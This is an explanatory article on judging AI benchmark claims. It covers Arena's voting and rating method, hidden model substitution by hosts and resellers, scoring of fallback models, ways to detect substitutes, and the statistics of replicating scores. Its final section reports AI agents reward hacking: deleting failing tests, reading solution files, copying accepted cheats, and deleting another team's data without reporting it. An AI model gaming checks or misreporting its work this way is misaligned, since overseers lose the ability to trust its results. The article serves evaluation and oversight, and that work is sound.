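A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, which stops people from simply voting for a favourite brand.

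Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for comparing competitors who have not all played each other. Each AI model has a strength, π, and the chance that model A beats model B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's rating will be about 70 points higher. If B also beats C in 60%, A's rating will be about 140 points above C's, and A's predicted share of votes against C will be 69%, even if voters have never compared the two.

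A model's rating is meaningful only when compared with another's, because the gap between them predicts how often voters will prefer one model's answer to the other's. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, with 1527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, with 1503. That 24-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's about 53% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

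Each rating also has a margin of error. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first at 1507 ± 5, from 27,189 votes, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1505 ± 4, from 72,099. These ranges overlap, so the votes did not establish which model people preferred. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins allow.

The method can correct for some voter biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation so that neither would affect the ratings.

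### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million contests with Arena's published rankings and with contests they had collected from the site themselves. The data covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked for Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard.

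Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under code names, see the results and publish only the version they chose, much as a presenter might film many attempts and show only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

To test the effect, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

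Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a company that can choose its highest score benefits from noise. The margins in the first experiment were about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level by luck.

The two sides disagreed about the size of this effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and in another they reported about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

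New votes correct for luck, but private testing still lets a company find the variant whose style voters like best. Arena defended this by arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is reasonable if people read the ranking as a measure of what voters like, but many read it as a ranking of ability.

Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena's data went mostly to a few companies. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. In the published paper, Singh and colleagues count 41 "fully open-source" models separately. Those received another 8.9%, which brings the total for both groups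 to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The data matter because companies can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each with one of Meta's Llama models on 500 questions selected from Arena. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons, while their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that another AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the answers. This makes the size of the gain on the real leaderboard uncertain, but it does not explain why MMLU scores did not improve too.

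### Llama 4 and the rules now in force

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled, because the Maverick they could use did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, reported that this version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer.

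In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site and promised to change its rules. The votes for the first version were genuine but didn't apply to the model that the public could get.

The current rules, which Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April, are stricter about that problem than about private testing. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models and early releases that a company promises to make public within two weeks. A company with an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the score until it can test the public version.

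Companies may still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with them. If a company tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under its earlier policy, LMArena did this only when a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published score for every variant and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The rules require neither, so readers still can't see how many variants scored lower than the one on the leaderboard.

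In July 2026 Arena introduced automatic scores that stand in while votes accumulate, so a new model's score may not come from human votes. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including the kind of developers whose models it ranks, and its annualised revenue has reached $100 million.

### What voters can't judge

Voters choose the answer they like, which isn't always the correct one. When Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes, it disagreed with 52% of them. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its own graders do better, and those graders' verdicts on open questions are also partly a matter of taste. But in one of Surge's examples, voters chose an answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*, which is a clear factual error.

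The questions come from whoever visits the site. Singh and colleagues note that in one published set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Some prompts are also repeated, and 7.3% of a sample from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

A large difference in ability can almost disappear from ratings based on public votes when most questions are easy and few voters can judge answers to the hard ones. Suppose model A gets 90% of hard questions right and model B gets 50%, hard questions make up a tenth of all votes, and voters otherwise like the two models equally. If every voter could spot a wrong answer, A would lead by about 14 rating points. If only one voter in five could, and the rest chose at random, A would lead by about 3 points, which is less than the margin of error on most ratings.

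This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 in November 2026, level with Fable 5.2, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in between. Voters may also prefer the older model's style. The rating can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the models on hard questions with known answers could.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. This criticism of the text ranking is fair. Since June 2026, Arena has had a separate ranking for longer tasks, based on signs such as whether users download the files a model makes or have to correct it. These signs can also mislead. Until September, one score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no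 mistakes got no credit.

Neither ranking tests the whole product a subscriber uses. An app may remember a user's earlier projects, search a company's files or add its own instructions, and any of these can make the same model more or less useful. A customer choosing between two apps will learn more from trying 20 of their own tasks in each than from a gap of a few points on Arena.

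## Finding out which model actually answered

Someone who tries 20 tasks in an app, or sends 2,000 questions through an API, learns about whatever system produced the answers. Often the only evidence of which system that was is a name on the screen or in the response. Several things can change behind that name:

- The provider may update the model without telling anyone. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.
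- A router may send some requests to a different model, for instance when the one the customer asked for is busy.
- The host may add a system prompt that the customer never sees.
- The host may run a compressed copy. Storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run and can make it slightly worse.
- A safety classifier may refuse a request or hand it to a weaker model.
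- Several companies may run the same downloadable weights with different software and settings.

A company can do most of these things without meaning to deceive anyone, but a tester who doesn't notice will still publish results under the wrong model's name.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said he had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further so that it would notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. He also published the weights.

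Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, tested the published files and got worse results than from the original Llama. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong, that the published files mixed several models, and that the version on his own company's system did better. He then gave a few people access to a model through a private API.

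Artificial Analysis also tested the version on a private API. This time the results were impressive, though still below the announced scores. The company said it could not verify what it was testing on a private API, in an account that the Hugging Face user Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. Shumer's side then published new weights, which did significantly worse than the private API. Artificial Analysis asked why anyone would publish a different version from the one it had tested, and got no clear answer at the time.

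Users found signs that the Reflection API was sometimes passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the API's answers seemed to refer to Claude directly.

Nearly a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published a post-mortem. Chaudhary's company, Glaive, had supplied the training data and run the API. He said he could reproduce some of the odd answers but denied that the API had ever used Claude. He blamed a bug in the test code for some of the inflated scores and published new ones, which VentureBeat (2024) set beside the originals:

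| Test | Announced | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary also released the weights, the training data and the test code. Anyone can therefore check what those weights can do, but not which model answered Artificial Analysis in September. One Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that calls itself Claude. But a model trained on text that Claude wrote might also pick up the name, even if no request reached Anthropic. The accusation has not been proved or disproved.

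Shumer admitted that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". For testers, the higher score from the private API was less useful than the lower one, because only the host could identify which model had produced the higher score. Anyone could download the weights behind the lower score and repeat the test.

### One set of weights on eleven hosts

Even when everybody agrees which weights a host is running, the results can differ. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis compared 11 companies that hosted gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published. It set each host the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics competition, 32 times, and asked for high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced the results:

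| Host | Median score over 32 runs |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% |
| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% |

The median run solved 28 problems on the best hosts and 11 on the worst. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and had advertised that they "retain original accuracy", which was untrue here. Azure's problem was an accident. A Microsoft engineer explained that old software had ignored the effort setting and run every request at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%. Amazon's median had fallen to 80.0%, and Google's Vertex service, new to the comparison, scored 83.3%.

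Someone who had tested the model only on Azure in early August would have blamed the model for the lost points. The comparison revealed the fault because other hosts were running the same weights and Artificial Analysis repeated the test often enough that the larger gaps were unlikely to be due to luck.

Resellers of models like GPT-5 and Gemini are harder to check, since only the developer and its partners have the weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to such models without documenting where the answers come from. They often sell in countries the developers don't serve. The study identified 17 such services and found 187 research papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review at conferences or journals.

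Zhang and colleagues examined three popular services closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each service. They also checked the writing patterns, or "fingerprints", of 24 models that the services sold. Eleven failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions.

These results show that the services did not reproduce the official models, but they can't always show why. Unstable software could lower a score without any substitution. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where a fingerprint matched a specific other model, and they treat even a match as support, not proof. They don't extend their findings to the other 14 services. Researchers who used one of the three services may have reported results for the wrong model.

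### Scoring a model that hands over some questions

Claude Fable 5 created a different problem in June 2026, because Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some requests in its place. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but API users had to turn this fallback on.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with the fallback on, using its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks, mostly on scientific questions. Fable 5 came first with 64.9 points, about five ahead of the best model from any other company, but that score includes Opus 4.8's answers.

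Suppose the stronger model would score 80% on every kind of task, the classifiers flag 8% of tasks, and the fallback model gets 60% of those right.

- If the fallback's answers count, the total is 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 60, or 78.4%.
- If every refusal counts as a failure, it is 0.92 × 80, or 73.6%.
- If the tester drops the flagged tasks, it is 80%.

Customers can use the first number to judge what to expect with the fallback switched on, and the second to judge what to expect without it. Researchers can use the third to see how well the stronger model does on the tasks its safeguards let through. The third number equals the model's underlying ability only because the example assumes that the flagged tasks are no harder than the rest. If the stronger model would have got only 40% of the flagged tasks right, its true score would be 76.8%, and dropping those tasks would overstate its ability.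 An outsider can't measure how it would do on them without access to the restricted Claude Mythos 5.

The differences can be much larger on real tests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, counting refusals as failures instead barely changed Fable 5's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions credited to Fable 5.

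Vals AI published enough detail about the next version to calculate all three scores. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and with 195 of 262 on SRE Bench. The last row below follows from those counts.

| Treatment of flagged tasks | Worked example | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
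|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answers | 78.4% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Count them as failures | 73.6% | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Drop them | 80.0% | 86.5% | 41.8% |

A company could truthfully describe Fable 5.1 as scoring 11%, 23% or 42% on SRE Bench. The 42% covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers in effect selected, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would do on the other 195.

A fair comparison between two companies' models needs to score both on the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, includes such a comparison. On the tasks Fable 5 completed without falling back to another model, it passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. When the tasks that fell back are included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The fallbacks therefore account for some of GPT-5.5's lead, but not all of it.

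Published fallback rates are also hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, which is compatible with 8% of test tasks because most people rarely ask about graduate-level chemistry. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in 2% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the rate as about 4% of output tokens, which can't be compared with 8% of tasks to show that the classifiers flagged less.

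The rate can also change under a fixed model name. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that, two days after launch, the company had changed the safeguard against helping rivals develop AI models so that it triggered a fallback. A tester who asked questions covered by that safeguard on 9 June and again on 12 June would have been testing two different systems.

### Recording who answered

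Testers can avoid most of this confusion by logging the model name from every response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each API response names the model that produced it. A refusal comes back as a normal response marked as a refusal, not as an error. After a conversation falls back, the API may send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those later answers carry no marker of a handover, because no model declined them, so a tester who looks only for refusals will miss the switch.

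Test software may hide the difference by default. Inspect, a program from the UK government's AI Security Institute for running AI tests, normally scores a refusal as zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this makes a refusal look exactly like a genuine failure, and describes a setting that reports refusals as errors instead. Inspect's fallback option also works only with Anthropic's own API. If a tester runs the same command through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the program issues a warning and ignores the option. In the worked example, two testers using different services would then report 78.4% and 73.6% for the same model and questions.

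A long task can pass from one model to another partway through. In tests by the biology software company LatchBio, most of Fable 5.1's refusals on several sets of tasks came after it had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result reflects the work of both models. The clearest solution is to report such tasks separately, as Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam did.

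### Checking for changes over time

When a provider does not announce a change, testers have to look for it themselves. Requesting a dated snapshot helps, but the systems around it can still change.

OpenAI's older API attaches a code to each answer, called a system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same settings, and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for the steadiest name, a dated snapshot, the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of answers.

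These figures show that a customer can't use the code to confirm that today's system is the one somebody tested last month. The quality of the answers may not have changed, though, since a new code may mean only a different server or a software update. OpenAI has marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

A tester can instead keep a private set of reference questions and ask them every week. This would have caught a fault like Azure's, but it often misses smaller changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their compressed copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA the compressed copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. A dishonest host could also recognise questions from well-known tests and send only those to the real model, so testers have good reason to write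 their own.

### Detecting a substitute

To detect a substitute, a tester needs something to compare the answers with. If the model's weights are open, the tester can run a trusted copy. If a reseller hosts the model, the tester can compare its answers with those from the official API. But if the official API itself is in doubt, outsiders have only the answers they saved earlier, and those may have come from the wrong model too.

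The easiest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" also made several other models misidentify themselves.

Another method is to train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier researchers had distinguished models from different families about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used similar classifiers to tell four models from their compressed copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

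A model equality test compares many answers statistically. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the API, then measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the two. The tester then shuffles the answers between the groups many times. If the original split shows a bigger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ. Cai and colleagues found that the test worked on some larger models when every answer came from a compressed copy, but was no better than chance when only 20% did. It can also raise false alarms, because honest hosts run the same model on different software.

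Token probabilities reveal more than text does, because even a small change to the weights shifts the probability a model gives each possible next token. Cai and colleagues judged this the strongest software method, although the probabilities vary somewhat with the hardware. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the weights, and the host has to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's gave none.

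*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to use probabilities when a host returns only text. The tester runs a trusted copy of the open weights and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all their answers a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and flags the host if there are more than honest hosts could plausibly produce.

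The company tested this method on real hosts of two open models, using 200 requests per check, at a cost of less than 16 cents in API charges. The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The company also tested two older methods, including the model equality test, after adjusting them to tolerate the same normal variation in honest services. Neither ever detected a 10% substitution.

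In all three of the weaker set-ups, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one of them, with ordinary user settings, the method never detected it at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Yet it detected the same older model 69% of the time when a different company hosted it. So a tester can't conclude that a host is honest just because this method doesn't flag it.

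To check resellers, *KBF* (2026) proposes a fingerprint based on the limits of what each model knows. The tester compares the reseller's fingerprint with one from the official API. In its test, the method caught all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. The detection result is strong, but 16 checks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 17%, and a false alarm could ruin an honest reseller.

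All these methods catch careless providers more reliably than ones determined to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a provider who can recognise the test questions can tune a new system to answer them as the old one did.

### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation would let customers check which model answered without guessing from its answers. The provider runs the model inside a sealed part of the chip, and the hardware signs a report that identifies the weights and software loaded there. A customer can compare this report with the one for the tested version without seeing the weights. Any change to the weights or software inside the sealed part would produce a different report.

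The loss of speed may be modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. Output fell by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. The first word took 9% to 16% longer to appear. They didn't test a model large enough to need many chips.

The harder problem is that providers have to choose to offer attestation. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the systems for managing the signing keys do not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale, and attestation would not stop a provider that controlled the whole process. If providers did adopt it, auditors who test models before release would gain the most, because they could confirm that the public later gets the same model.

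## Measuring a capability through the API

Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model. A tester who can record which model is answering can run the same tests through the API and compare the scores. The two scores may not measure the same thing if the tester uses a different prompt, reasoning effort or number of attempts.

Governments' AI institutes have begun to agree on how to measure capabilities this way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice for tests that software can grade. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance as the network's first, written to support third-party evaluators. The guidance doesn't cover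 tests of agents, which the network plans to address next, or how to interpret results.

### Replicating a published score

Suppose a company announces that its model scores 84% on a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. (The company and its score are invented.) An outsider with API access could check the claim in eight steps, which draw partly on the network's guidance:

1. Restate the claim. Write down every condition the company gives, from the snapshot to the number of attempts, then list the ones it leaves out. Decide now which results would count against the claim.
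2. Get the same version of the test, since test makers correct and add questions. Read some of the questions and check how the grading works. If the model saw the answers in training, a replication will reproduce the inflated score, so this procedure can't detect that problem.
3. Match the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, the token limit and the number of attempts. Use the company's own API if possible, because another host may run the model differently. If the company won't disclose a setting, report results for each plausible value.
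4. Pilot the test on a few questions. This catches faults such as a grader that rejects "(B)" because the answer key has "B", or a token limit that cuts the model off before it answers. Five questions reveal only gross faults, though. A model that normally scores 84% will miss at least one of five more than half the time.
5. Run the whole test several times, with each question in a new conversation. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness, partly because of how servers process requests in batches.
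6. Read the transcripts, starting with the failures and the surprising successes. Separate refusals and misread instructions from genuinely wrong answers.
7. Calculate how far luck could have moved each score, and compare that with the gap between them.
8. Report the result with its dates, settings, number of runs and cost, and keep the full logs. Sixteen runs of 198 questions produce 3,168 answers. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens at $25 per million, the bill is about $800.

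Some test questions have no single right answer, so another language model often grades the responses. The network advises testers to compare the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and to keep the logs of both the grader and the model under test.

### Two kinds of luck

Suppose the company's 84% came from a single run, and the outsider's average over sixteen runs is 80%. Whether the four-point gap matters depends on which kind of random variation could have produced it.

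One source of luck is the choice of questions. The test's 198 questions are a sample of the similar questions its makers could have written, and a different sample might have been easier. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by luck, and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value. For a score of p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 points. The gap looks unremarkable by that measure.

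The company and the outsider used the same questions, so an easy set would have raised both scores. The remaining explanation is random variation between runs. If the model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20%, only that 20% can change between runs. With 198 questions, the standard error of one run is √(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 198), or 1.6 points. For the average of sixteen runs, it is a quarter of that, or 0.4 points.

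| What the tester wants to predict | Standard error, one run | Standard error, mean of sixteen runs |
|---|---|---|
| The score on the same 198 questions | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| The score on 198 new questions of the same kind | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

The gap between 84% and 80% has a standard error of √(1.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.6 points. The two scores are 2.4 standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1.5% of the time. The outsider should suspect that the company used different settings.

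Fifteen more runs make the score on these questions much more precise, but a better prediction about other questions takes more questions.

After sixteen runs, an outsider can separate the reliable questions from the uncertain ones by counting how often the model got each one right, then calculate the run-to-run error from those counts. Readers can't do this when a company publishes only one score from one run.

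One setting to check first is how the company combined its attempts. If it counted a question as solved when any of four attempts was right, the same model would score about 89%. If it took the most common of sixteen answers, the score could approach 90%, because the right answer gets half the votes on each uncertain question and the rest are split among several wrong options. Picking the best single run raises the score less, since the company would need about 100 runs for the best one to average 84%.

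### Keeping tuning separate from scoring

A tester may also suspect that the model can do better than it did with the company's settings. Checking this requires trying different prompts and settings, which again lets the tester choose which results to report. If a tester runs the test once with each of 20 equally good prompts and reports the best result, that result will be about 3 points too high on average, solely because of random variation between runs.

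The network considers tuning on the scored questions one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for learning how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the tester doesn't look at until the final run.

Splitting a small test this way makes the score less precise. With 198 questions, the final group would contain only 40 to 59, and the standard error for new questions would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the groups usually matters more. On a test this small, it would be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the score.

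To compare two models' scores, testers need to grade both models the same way, but they don't always need to use the same prompt. The prompt should stay constant in a test of how well it works, but a test of what each model can do should let the tester find a good prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. When prompts differ, the tester should spend similar effort on each model and record every setting tried, including those that didn't work.

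### How eight companies' scores held up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of leading models, checked companies' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It considered models released between 2023 and 2025, took each developer's best model among those it had tested, and compared the published score with its own:

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference (points) |
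|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seemed rare.

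This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but the check couldn't have detected small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a company's score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to be flagged. Those errors are about the size that the choice of 198 questions would produce. Since everyone used the same questions, that variation should cancel out when scores are compared, and a check based only on run-to-run variation would have been stricter. With the run-to-run errors from the invented example, the gap for Llama 4 Maverick would be 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.0, which is still too small to support an accusation against Meta.

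Six of the companies' eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across all eight was only 0.7 points. A buyer who relied on those scores would rarely have chosen the wrong model as a result.

GPQA Diamond is an easy test to replicate, because each question has four options and the model needs no tools. Epoch AI warns that its finding may not apply to other tests. Testing agents involves many more choices about tools, time limits and budgets, which gives companies more ways to get a higher score without reporting anything false.

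### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a company's score and an independent one involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to write. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of them. No other model had reached 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI reported that the model solved only about 10%.

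TechCrunch reported several explanations at the time. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the earlier version of the test had 180 problems and the newer one had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, said the public model was a different one, tuned for chat and other products, and ran with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's.

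If the set of 290 problems included all 180 old ones, the new problems can't account for the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the old problems, or 45, would still score 15.5% on the larger set if it failed every new one. Luck is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the two scores are about four standard errors apart. Most of the difference probably came from the model and the computing power it used.

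OpenAI may well have had a system that could solve a quarter of the problems, but its customers did not get that system in April. The company had said in December that achieving the score used a lot of computing. It didn't give the cost or name a snapshot that outsiders could later request, so readers couldn't tell how close the eventual product would come to 25%.

### Why testers have to read the transcripts

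Even a score that replicates perfectly can be wrong, because a model may cheat the same way every time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the automatic check without doing what the task was meant to measure. The model might find the answers online, delete a test that its code fails, or open a solution file left on the test computer.

Models can inflate their scores by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. All but one of the models cheated, and the most inflated score was five times too high.

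Earlier audits found much less cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another cybersecurity test, and that a separate study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% in the Dreadnode study. The audits covered different runs, so a tester can't assume that either the low or the high rate applies to a new test. When the researchers added a few lines of text setting strict rules and warning the models that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating.

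The success rule can encourage cheating too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testers therefore need to keep some tests hidden. They should also stop agents from seeing one another's work, unless they want to measure teamwork. Shared work would also undermine the error calculation, which assumes the runs are independent.

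In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. It would have received full marks on a check that measured only free space.

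The rates below for the Anthropic models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The other rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
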